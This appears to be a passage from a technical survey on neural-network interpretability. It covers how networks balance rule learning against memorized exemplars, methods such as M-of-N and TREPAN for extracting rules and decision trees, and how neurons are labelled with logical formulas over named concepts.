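Colour alone explains all three labels, but shape alone does not, because diamonds appear as both "dax" and "fep". A learner that follows the simplest rule therefore labels the green circle "dax". A learner that compares examples has no reason to prefer either label, because the green circle is equally similar to a dax, which shares its colour, and a fep, which shares its shape.

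In Medin and Schaffer's formula, if each mismatch counts as 0.5, the green circle has a similarity of 0.5 to AX, 0.25 to AW and 0.5 to BW, so the probability of "dax" is 0.5/1.25, or 40%. Showing BW twice as often, to balance the two labels, raises the probability to 57%. Both are close to 50%, whereas the rule gives a definite answer.

A learner could also fail on BX because it never learned the colours, or because it finds shape easier to learn. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore added two conditions. In the cue-conflict condition, the learner sees only purple circles and green diamonds, so colour and shape predict the label equally well, and its answer on the green circle shows which feature it prefers. In the zero-shot condition, it sees only purple and green diamonds, so circles are new to it. Rule users and exemplar users should both answer "dax", because the green circle shares only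 its colour with any example.

The exemplar-versus-rule score is the difference between two accuracies on the held-out combination:

EvR = accuracy after zero-shot training − accuracy after partial exposure

Partial exposure adds purple circles, which the colour rule already classifies correctly. A model that uses the rule gives the same answer as before, so it scores 0. An exemplar model now has a circle labelled "fep" in memory, so its accuracy falls. In Medin and Schaffer's formula with balanced labels, the probability of "dax" falls from 67% to 57% if a mismatch counts as 0.5, and from 91% to 65% if it counts as 0.1. So a pure exemplar model can have quite a low score if it treats distant items as fairly similar.

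### Linear models, Gaussian processes and neural networks

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the score on models whose behaviour they already understood. The inputs were points in a plane, clustered around the corners of a square, and one coordinate determined the label. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored zero. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training points, scored high, especially when similarity fell off quickly with distance. Giving the linear model the product of the two coordinates as an extra input raised its score, and adding a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero brought it back down. Neural networks scored in between. Widening a very small network raised its score, but widening it beyond a certain size made little difference.

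The differences were larger on real data. The researchers trained an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to tell positive from negative film reviews, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Its accuracy on the held-out combination was 84% after zero-shot training and 30.1% after partial exposure, for a score of 0.54. An exemplar user with no preference between the features would have been right about half the time. The network did worse because "film" was easier for it to learn than sentiment, as its 19.7% accuracy in the cue-conflict condition shows. The score therefore reflects both the network's use of exemplars and its preference for "film".

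To separate the score from a network's preference for one attribute over another, the researchers trained image networks on photographs of faces, using six pairs of attributes such as "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick". The score was still positive when they statistically controlled for preference, and it did not depend on network size. In one case, a small network learned to tell men from women without seeing any blond men. It classified 60% of blond men correctly when its training data included blond women, and 75% when the researchers removed those photographs.

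Partial exposure also correlates the irrelevant feature with the label, so the score might measure only sensitivity to correlations. Dasgupta and colleagues argue against this by showing that other mixtures of the four combinations, with the same correlation of 0.58, did much less harm. But this comparison is weaker than it looks because, by their formula, any other balanced mixture with that correlation must include some examples of the held-out combination.

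### Learning from weights and from context

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues applied the test to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer can draw on its weights, which are fixed by training, and on its context, the text or examples in its current input. The researchers trained small transformers on stimuli built from 64 numbers, 32 for each feature.

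To test generalization from weights, they trained a transformer on AX, AW and BW with fixed labels and then presented BX. Its answers followed the rule completely. To test generalization from context, they first trained a transformer on short sequences whose labels changed at random between sequences, so that it had to use the examples in each sequence. They then put AX, AW and BW in the context and asked for the label of BX. It gave the two candidate labels equally often, as an exemplar user would.

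Language models of the time behaved differently. Chan and colleagues gave a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) a few examples that paired shape and colour words with nonsense labels, and it generalized from them partly by rule. A model with 7 billion parameters did so less, and one with 1 billion was effectively exemplar-based. They suggested that large models pick up the rule-like structure of language itself. In support, they found that a small transformer followed the rule in context after training on sequences that required it. Adding layers instead did not have this effect. They did not test what the language models had learned in their weights, which would have required control over the original training data.

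The two papers' findings about weights seem to conflict. The networks of Dasgupta and colleagues relied partly on exemplars, while the transformers of Chan and colleagues followed the rule exactly. One difference is that the transformers' two features were equally easy to learn and came in separate halves of the input, unlike sentiment and the word "film". This can't be the whole explanation, because the features of the points in the plane were also separate and equally easy to learn, yet neural networks still had positive scores there. The clusters in the plane were wider relative to the distances between them, so a slightly curved boundary could misclassify some points. The architectures also differed, and neither group trained a transformer and another kind of network on the same stimuli, so we don't know which difference matters.

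*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* uses a harder test than the partial-exposure test, with cases where similarity leads to the wrong answer rather than to no clear answer.

The 2026 paper studies cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and the experiments hide some of them during training. Under the Rule 30 automaton, the pattern 110 produces 0. Of the three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 111 produces 0 but 100 and 010 produce 1, so a majority vote among them would wrongly predict 1. Transformers still recovered the correct output for 110 in all ten training runs. Other patterns were harder to recover, and under Rule 150 no pattern was recovered in every run of the same length.

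### Categories first, memorization later

A network may also follow a rule at one stage of training and rely on stored examples at another. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) tracked this in small transformers trained on artificial languages.

The researchers' first language has 250 tokens in five categories of 50. A token from category M always precedes one from N, and a token from P always precedes one from Q. The fifth category is filler. Each of the 5,000 possible MN and PQ pairs occurs once in the data, and the researchers held out a tenth of the sequences for testing. A network that only stored pairs would have no basis for predicting a held-out pair. The two larger transformers learned to predict the right category within about 1,000 updates.

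The researchers also tested vectors that correspond to no token. They averaged the input vectors of the M tokens and those of the P tokens, then gave the network vectors from the line between the two averages. In the largest network, vectors near the M end predicted N and vectors near the P end predicted Q after only 300 updates. This pattern had weakened by 76,000 updates and later disappeared, until even the average of the M tokens no longer predicted N. A description such as "vectors in this region predict N" would have been true early in training and false later.

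The second language measures memorization in bits. It has six categories of ten tokens, and every string consists of the categories A, B, C, D and E in that order, with a token from U at the start or the end. The cost of a string is −log₂ of the probability the network gives it. A network that knows nothing spreads its probability over all 60 tokens at each position, while one that knows the grammar perfectly chooses only between two orders and ten tokens per position:

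No knowledge: 6 × log₂60 = 35.44 bits
Perfect grammar: 1 + 6 × log₂10 = 20.93 bits
Difference: −14.51 bits

Knowledge of the grammar alone cannot lower the loss by more than 14.51 bits. If the loss on training strings falls further, the network must have learned which strings were in the training data. The training data contained a million strings, half of all grammatical strings, so even perfect memorization would leave a loss of log₂1,000,000 = 19.93 bits, only one bit less than knowing the grammar would. The loss on held-out strings, however, can rise without limit.

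In all three networks Wang and colleagues trained, the losses on training strings and held-out strings fell together towards the baseline. In the smallest network, with one layer and vectors of length 8, both stayed near the baseline for the full million updates. In the middle network, the two losses diverged, and by the end a held-out string had a higher loss than about 88% of training strings. In the largest network, with four layers and vectors of length 64, the figure was almost 100%.

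These results show that the networks generalized early, but the second language is weaker evidence than the first that they formed categories. A table of which token follows which could not explain the results on the first language, but it would also reach −14.51 bits on held-out strings from the second, because every permitted pair of neighbouring tokens occurs many times in that language's training data.

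### Does memorization come first?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report in *How much do language models memorize?* that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. They measured capacity by training transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, they counted as unintended memorization only what a model knew about its training data beyond what a reference model could predict. Once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, this memorization decreased and performance on new text improved.

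Wang and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to this account, but the two groups measured order differently. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of increasing size, so in their account "first" means "on smaller datasets". Wang and colleagues followed single networks over time. A network could generalize early in its training and still end up memorizing because its dataset is small.

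A rough calculation suggests that the two accounts are consistent. Recording which half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations occurred in training takes about 100,000 bits. Judging by their layer sizes, the three networks have about 2,000, 30,000 and 210,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest could store only about 7,000 bits. The middle one could store roughly the required amount, and the largest several times more. This matches the order in which they memorized. However, the 3.6 figure is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in a different family of transformers, and at that rate the middle network would have far too little capacity.

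### Verb classes in a language model

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied the order in which GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text, learns differences between verbs. The phrase "to the" introduces a recipient after verbs such as "give" and "sell", and a place after verbs such as "go" and "walk". They compared the model's next-word predictions for each verb throughout training. Differences between these two classes appeared about 50 training steps before differences among verbs of the same class. For another two classes, both kinds of difference appeared together. A simple model that counted which words occur with each verb showed differences between individual verbs first, and Jian and Manning concluded that abstraction drives learning in GPT-2.

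Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that the order alone can't support this conclusion. They simulated learners that store separate counts for each verb and share nothing between verbs. With a vocabulary of V words, such a learner estimates the probability of a word after a verb as

(count of the word after this verb + k) / (total count for this verb + kV)

A large k makes each observation matter less. With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least about 98% of simulations. With k = 1, class differences appeared first in 70%, even though the learner had no classes. This is partly because the test for classes only requires verbs in one class to be closer to each other than to the other class, while the test for individual differences requires those differences to exceed a fixed size.

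This criticism does not apply to Wang and colleagues' held-out pairs, because a learner that kept separate counts for each token could not predict them. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a network. Much of what a network learns about "give" also applies to "sell".

### Rules and facts in one network

Many tasks require both learning rules and memorizing facts. For example, English speakers can form "jumped" by a rule but have to memorize "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which a fraction ε of the training examples are facts, with random labels, and the labels of the rest follow a linear rule. The learner is not told which examples are facts. Its memorization error is the share of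 facts it gets wrong, and its generalization error is how often it breaks the rule on new inputs.

A linear classifier has to trade one error against the other, because a classifier that has found the rule gets only half the random labels right. A kernel machine can do better. One kernel that Farné and colleagues use is

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

Here ρ measures the overlap of two inputs, which is 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated high-dimensional inputs. If ρ is 0.02, ρ² is only 0.0004. The second term therefore matters mainly when an input is one of the stored examples, which lets the machine recall facts. The first term adds up weak similarities across all examples and recovers the rule.

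The ratio of μ₁ to μ⋆ sets the balance. For one common training method, Farné and colleagues derived a ratio at which the kernel machine recalls every fact and also makes as few errors on new inputs as any kernel they consider. When 10% of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, its error on new inputs is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. The relative gap grows with more data, because the kernel machine's error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, while the best possible error falls in inverse proportion to the number itself.

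The researchers then tested image networks on correctly labeled photographs of cats and dogs, mixed with 1,228 photographs of cars with random labels. They froze all but the final layer of each network and fitted that layer with different penalties on large weights. With a trained four-layer network, the version best at telling new cats from dogs still gave every car its assigned label. With an untrained two-layer network, the best version gave many of the cars a different label from the one assigned. A short condition could describe how the four-layer network separates cats from dogs, but its answers on the cars would have to be listed individually.

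### What pushes a network towards rules

Data diversity has the clearest effect on whether a network learns a rule. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains, each defined by a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A network can predict the next state by counting transitions in the current sequence, which works for any chain, or by identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and using a stored copy of its table. The networks ended up using stored tables when K was small and counting when K was large. For a range of K in between, they learned to count first and later switched to stored tables.

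Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower end of this range to which of the two mechanisms the network learns faster, and the upper end to a limit on how many tables it can represent. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* also attributes the switch in a similar task to the speed of learning, and argues against capacity as the cause. Capacity may therefore determine whether a network eventually memorizes, but not what it learns first.

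Adding training data from a second rule can prevent or enable generalization. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), a transformer generalized after training on 30% of the examples of one rule, but failed to when 5% of the examples of another rule were added. A larger amount of data from a second rule enabled the network to generalize on a rule it could not learn from 30% of that rule's examples alone. The number of examples of a single rule also has mixed effects. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) found that, with large datasets, a network learned long rule-generated outputs before much shorter random ones, but beyond a certain dataset size, more data increased the number of updates it needed to generalize.

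Repetition favours memorization. In the toy network of Henighan and colleagues, a few repeated inputs displaced general features. Wang and colleagues used the same 8,000 sequences throughout their first experiment. Their largest network had trained on each sequence two or three times when its categories appeared, and about 4,000 times by the end. Because repetition increased with training time, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

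Longer training can lead a network either to memorize or to learn a rule. The networks of Gibson and colleagues could switch to stored tables without seeing the same sequence twice, although they did see the same chains repeatedly. In grokking, a network fits its training examples first and generalizes only much later, so stopping training early would leave it with the memorized solution.

The effect of model size depends on the data and on whether the information is in the training set or in the context. Larger networks memorized more of the artificial languages because they could store the training strings and were trained on them many times. The larger language models of Chan and colleagues were more rule-based, but with examples given in the context, after training on a very large and varied body of text.

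## Extracting rules and decision trees from a trained network

A neural network stores the rules it learns only as weights. Since the late 1980s, researchers have written algorithms that turn trained networks into rules a person can read. One approach is to work out from the weights of each unit (an older word for neuron) which combinations of inputs make it fire. The other is to ignore the weights, have the network classify many inputs, and fit a readable model to its outputs. These correspond to Carnap's two ways of investigating a robot, from its blueprint and from its behaviour.

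### Reading rules off the weights

In this example, a unit has three inputs, A, B and C, each either on (1) or off (0). The unit multiplies each input by a weight of 4, sums the results and adds a constant bias of −7. It fires when the total is above zero.

| Inputs on | Total | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7 | no |
| One | −3 | no |
| Two | 1 | yes |
| Three | 5 | yes |

The unit therefore fires exactly when at least two inputs are on.

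The obvious way to find such conditions automatically is to search for sets of inputs that make the unit fire regardless of the other inputs. Here the search finds {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The last is redundant, which leaves three rules: "A and B", "A and C", and "B and C". *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) calls this the subset method and points out that the search grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets to consider, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. The list of rules can also become very long. If a unit has 20 equally weighted inputs and fires when at least ten are on, describing it takes 184,756 "and" rules.

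Towell and Shavlik's own method produces rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". One such rule is enough for the unit with 20 inputs, and the unit with three inputs becomes "at least 2 of {A, B, C}". The method avoids most of the search by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so that only the number of them that are on matters. It has six steps:

1. Group each unit's inputs by weight.
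2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that never affect whether the unit fires.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, since the earlier steps may have changed when units fire.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this to plain M-of-N rules.

In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit has four inputs with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average weight of 6.1. Suppose the weighted sum must exceed 11 for the unit to activate. One heavy input and all four light ones give only 10.5, while two heavy inputs alone give 12.2. The light inputs cannot change the outcome, so step 3 removes them, and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs are active".

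The method assumes that units are almost fully on or off. Our three-input unit doesn't quite meet this assumption, because the usual activation function turns a total of 1 into an activation of about 0.73. Towell and Shavlik make the function at least five times steeper in step 4, which would raise the activation to 0.99.

### Why the inputs need names

A rule such as "at least 2 of {A, B, C}" is useful only to someone who knows what A, B and C are. Towell and Shavlik tested their method on networks that recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the expression of a gene begins. Each input had an obvious name because it stood for one of the four nucleotides at one of 57 positions. The hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output, also had names because the researchers had built the network from rules in the biological literature, with a unit for each concept in those rules.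 They assumed that training would not change what the units stood for. They list as a limitation that the method needs a network that is understandable from the start.

The middle-layer units of most networks have no such names, so a rule for one of them might be "at least 2 of {unit 14, unit 90, unit 311}". Someone could replace each unit with its own rule until only named inputs remain, but the rule would get longer with every layer.

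The method worked well on the promoter network, which did have names. It reduced about 3,000 connections to nine rules, although several were still weighted sums. The subset method produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, even with a cap on the number of rules per unit. The M-of-N rules left out a part of the original theory that concerned the twist of the DNA, which Towell and Shavlik took as evidence that nucleotides outside the two main binding sites matter less than the theory suggested.

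### Treating the network as an oracle

TREPAN, an algorithm described by Craven and Shavlik in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a decision tree, a flowchart of questions in which each path ends in a classification. It doesn't examine the hidden units, so only the network's inputs need names. Programs that build trees directly from data have few examples left for choosing the lower questions, but TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and use the network to label them.

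TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then starts with a tree that has a single endpoint, or leaf, and expands it by repeating the following steps.

**Choose a node.** TREPAN expands the leaf where the tree has the most to gain, which it estimates as

reach × (1 − fidelity)

TREPAN scores each leaf by multiplying its reach by one minus its fidelity. Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf with 40% reach and 90% fidelity scores 0.04. A leaf with 10% reach and 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first.

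TREPAN generates queries by creating random inputs that satisfy all the answers on the path to the leaf. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing a question, counting both training examples and generated ones.

**Label them.** The network classifies the generated inputs.

To choose a split, TREPAN first finds the single-feature question that best separates the classes. It then tries to improve it by building an M-of-N question, adding one condition at a time and either keeping M the same or raising it by one.

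A node remains a leaf if there is more than a 95% chance that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to the same class. The process ends when no leaves are left to expand or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

On the three-input unit, with all eight inputs equally likely, "Is A on?" separates the classes poorly, because the unit fires on three of the four inputs with A on and on one of the four with A off. "Are A and B both on?" is better, because the unit always fires if the answer is yes. Adding C gives "Are at least 2 of {A, B, C} on?", which separates the classes perfectly, so the tree needs only this question. A tree restricted to questions about single inputs would need five questions.

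TREPAN thus finds the same rule as the M-of-N method without reading any weights, so its success doesn't show that a network works by rules. Craven and Shavlik note that it could also extract trees from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store their examples and label a new input by the closest ones. Because TREPAN models each feature separately when it generates queries, it can combine values that never occur together in real data, and the tree may include questions that matter only for these unrealistic inputs.

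The same approach now uses language models as the oracle. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) grows a tree from the answers of a supervising language model. It starts with short rules, and when an answer contradicts one, it splits that rule at the first feature on which the two cases differ. Cases that no trusted rule covers go to the language model.

### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

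Accuracy is the share of test examples that a tree or set of rules classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the network, even when that answer is wrong. Comprehensibility is how easily people can understand the tree or rules. Craven and Shavlik reported all three for four tasks, using the number of questions in a tree as one measure of comprehensibility. They also compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data.

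| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN questions | C4.5 accuracy | C4.5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 71.0% | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 84.4% | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 90.3% | 155.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 89.2% | 20.1 |

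TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. Learning from a network can therefore produce a more accurate tree than learning directly from the network's training data, probably in part because the network can label unlimited new examples.

On promoters, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. Because there are only two classes, the network's accuracy, the tree's accuracy and their rate of agreement determine how the errors overlap. The network was wrong on 9.4% of examples. Of all examples, the tree corrected the network's error on about 5.7%, repeated it on about 3.8%, and made a new error on about 8.7%. The corrections help someone who wants to find promoters, but they mislead someone who wants to know what the network does as much as the new errors do.

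Towell and Shavlik found a similar pattern in a second DNA task. Their M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 95% of the training examples it classified correctly, but on only 31% of those it got wrong. They think extraction can improve accuracy because it removes many small weights that fit accidents of the training data. Close agreement with the network does not guarantee accuracy. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model had an agreement score of 0.92 with a network that predicts medical costs, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

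High fidelity can also be misleading when the network is usually right, because any accurate rule will then agree with it most of the time. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models trained to classify text, for example as toxic or not. It names the variables by translating the model's internal activations into words from its vocabulary, then learns a rule that combines the variables. On average across six tasks, the rules matched 76.7% of the model's decisions with one variable and 88.8% with 16. But on the 281 test examples that the models got wrong, the rules matched only 66.2% of the models' decisions, where guessing would match half.

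Gao and colleagues then refitted the rules to the correct labels instead of the model's answers, keeping the same variables. Average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the rules and the model both matching the correct labels, so agreement on the model's errors is more informative than overall agreement.

Comprehensibility is harder to measure. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, distinguish testing whether an explanation is useful to people from testing whether it reflects the model, and note that more abstract explanations tend to be easier to understand but less faithful. Craven and Shavlik did not test their trees on people, and their two measures of size sometimes rank trees differently. TREPAN's promoter trees had fewer questions than C4.5's but about twice as many symbols, because an M-of-N question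 lists several conditions.

The size of a description also depends on the language it uses. In an artificial problem used by Towell and Shavlik, an example belongs to the category if exactly two of six conditions are true. Describing this with "and" rules takes 15 rules of six conditions each. In M-of-N form, it takes a single rule, which requires that at least two of the six conditions are true and that it is not the case that at least three are.

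All these fidelity figures come from samples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts sample-based fidelity with a guarantee that the readable model gives the same answer as the original on every input. The three-input unit has eight possible inputs, so anyone can check its rule on all of them. The promoter network has 4⁵⁷ possible input sequences, or about 2 × 10³⁴, which is too many to test one by one, so a complete check would require reasoning about the weights. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies how hard it is to verify that a rule about a network holds for every input.

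### Programs and rules from transformers

An M-of-N rule has a fixed list of inputs, but a transformer accepts texts of different lengths, so a full description of a transformer has to work for any length. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts short programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. The method first translates the whole network into a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace a rescaling step called layer normalization. Most variables in the final programs have one entry for each token or each position in the text, which largely solves the problem of naming them.

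The exact program is usually far too long to read, since it has separate variables for every path through the network. Huang and colleagues therefore remove the parts that have little effect on the output. They count the extraction as successful if the short program matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of test inputs. For one network trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the exact program had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced it to three. The short program calculates how often each character occurs, uses these frequencies as scores, and picks the highest-scoring character.

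Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For networks that could handle the longer inputs, extraction worked on nine of 14 simple formal languages and on all eight algorithmic tasks where any network could handle those lengths. It failed for networks that could not. This fits the idea that networks generalize to longer inputs when they have learned a short program, but the test itself may explain part of the result. The program had to match the network on long inputs too, where a network that fails to generalize may behave erratically. When the researchers required a match only on lengths seen in training, they could extract programs from some of the networks that failed to generalize, but not all.

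Another option is to design the network so that extraction is easy. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built a transformer that avoids superposition by storing each quantity as a separate number, and converted it into Python code after training. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extraction after ordinary training always leaves a gap in fidelity, and so favors networks that can be read directly as logical formulas. The exact translation by Huang and colleagues suggests that, at least in some networks, the gap comes from shortening the program. Specially designed networks also can't explain existing models, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program.

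Rules for individual features are a more modest goal. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the weights of GPT-2 small's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. It uses SAE features as the inputs and outputs of each head. For each pair of input features, the weights determine how strongly one attends to the other, and whether this raises or lowers the output feature. For example, one output feature follows the rule "'If' appears earlier, and the current word is 'then'".

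About 100 rules of this kind, joined by "or", described most features well, but the test was fairly easy because it compared only each feature's strongest activations with cases where the feature did not activate at all. The weights also revealed conditions that a list of top examples would not show. For example, one feature fires at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" appears in the text. Friedman and colleagues found such exceptions for more than a quarter of features in the first layer.

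The fit was worse in higher layers, where the rules are also harder to read. In the first layer, the input features correspond to particular tokens, so the rules are in plain words. In higher layers, someone has to describe the input features before the rules can be read.

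## Searching for logical formulas over labelled concepts

Researchers can avoid the problem of unnamed inputs by starting from concepts that already have names. They take images in which people have labelled every instance of concepts such as water, wheels and lamps, and record where a neuron fires. They then search for the logical formula over those labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that best matches where the neuron fires.

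### Matching a neuron to one concept

The simplest version looks for a single label. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied it to convolutional networks, in which each neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each part of the image. They merged several collections of labelled images into a dataset called Broden, which covers almost 1,200 scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for a pixel on a black cat's leg.

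For each neuron, the method sets a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. This area, called the mask, is the neuron's exemplar set, with pixels in place of whole images. The method compares the mask with each concept's pixels across the dataset by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either)

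The neuron gets the label with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues call it a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

This cut-off looks low partly because the threshold limits the possible score. If sky covers 10% of all pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, so even a neuron that fires only on sky would at best barely qualify as a sky detector.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images with a neuron's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only neurons for which people had already agreed with a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because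 Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to.

The procedure also works for other feature vectors, since one can apply the threshold to the score w·h instead of to a neuron's activation. Bau and colleagues used this to test whether neurons match labelled concepts better than random directions do. In one layer of one network, they replaced the 256 neurons with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, which together carry the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The experiment does not show how neurons compare with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder.

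### Building a formula step by step

A single label can be too narrow or too broad to describe a neuron. For example, Bau and colleagues found a neuron that fired on both horses and dogs. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the single label with a formula that combines labels using AND, OR and NOT.

Suppose a neuron fires on 10 regions of the images in a dataset. The table shows how the score changes as the formula grows.

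| Formula | Regions covered | Shared with the neuron | Regions in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 12 | 6 | 16 | 0.38 |
| water OR river | 15 | 8 | 17 | 0.47 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |

Adding "river" brings in three more regions, and the neuron fires on two of them. Excluding blue regions then removes five regions where the neuron does not fire and none where it does. Mu and Andreas found a real neuron with this formula, but the numbers here are invented.

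Trying every formula would take too long. With the 1,105 concepts Mu and Andreas used, there are about 12 billion ways to chain three of them. They used beam search, which scores all the single concepts and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every other concept, using each operator in turn, scores the roughly 33,000 resulting formulas, and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

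When the IoU is low, adding a concept with OR raises it more easily than excluding one with AND NOT. Adding a concept raises the IoU whenever the ratio of new hits to new misses is higher than the current IoU. In the example, "river" adds two hits and one miss, a ratio of 2, well above the current IoU of 0.38. At an IoU of 0.06, a concept that adds 16 misses for every hit still raises the score. Excluding a concept raises the IoU only if the ratio of lost hits to removed misses is lower than the current IoU, so at 0.06 the exclusion has to remove about 17 misses for every hit it loses.

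When scores are low, the search can nearly always improve them by adding more alternatives. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially, and report that most formulas from Mu and Andreas's method used OR.

### Results for scenes and sentences

Mu and Andreas first studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network. The average IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas increased it only slightly.

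One neuron was labelled "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula of three concepts scored 0.12, and the best formula of ten scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula included baseball fields, tennis courts, badminton courts and volleyball courts, and excluded football fields. The neuron evidently responds to sports fields in general, but the formula does not contain "sports field" and is closer to a list of kinds of sports field. A reader still has to infer the general condition, although this is easier from eight kinds than from hundreds of images.

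To see how often this works, Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. The 88 meaningful neurons were of three kinds:

- 50 had formulas whose words were related, such as several kinds of tower.
- 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated but whose images had something visible in common. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a neuron that responds to vertical rails.
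- 10 responded to a restricted version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

An IoU of 0.099 is still low. La Rosa and colleagues found that, on average, formulas of up to three concepts covered only 15% of the area where the neuron fired strongly, and the neuron fired strongly on only 18% of the area the formulas covered. The formulas are therefore better as clues to what a neuron responds to than as conditions for predicting when it fires.

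Long explanations are also hard to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave 125 people weighted lists of concepts that explained a network's scene predictions. With 8 concepts, people recognised about 72% of those present in an image, but with 32 they recognised only 57%. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts in an explanation. People who saw explanations with 8 concepts predicted the network's output correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw example images, a small difference given how much individuals varied.

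The second network Mu and Andreas studied compares two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The available concepts were mostly whether one of the sentences contained a particular common word or part of speech, plus a measure of how many words the sentences shared. Many neurons followed simple rules. One fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", and another mainly when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second. Both pushed the network towards answering "contradiction".

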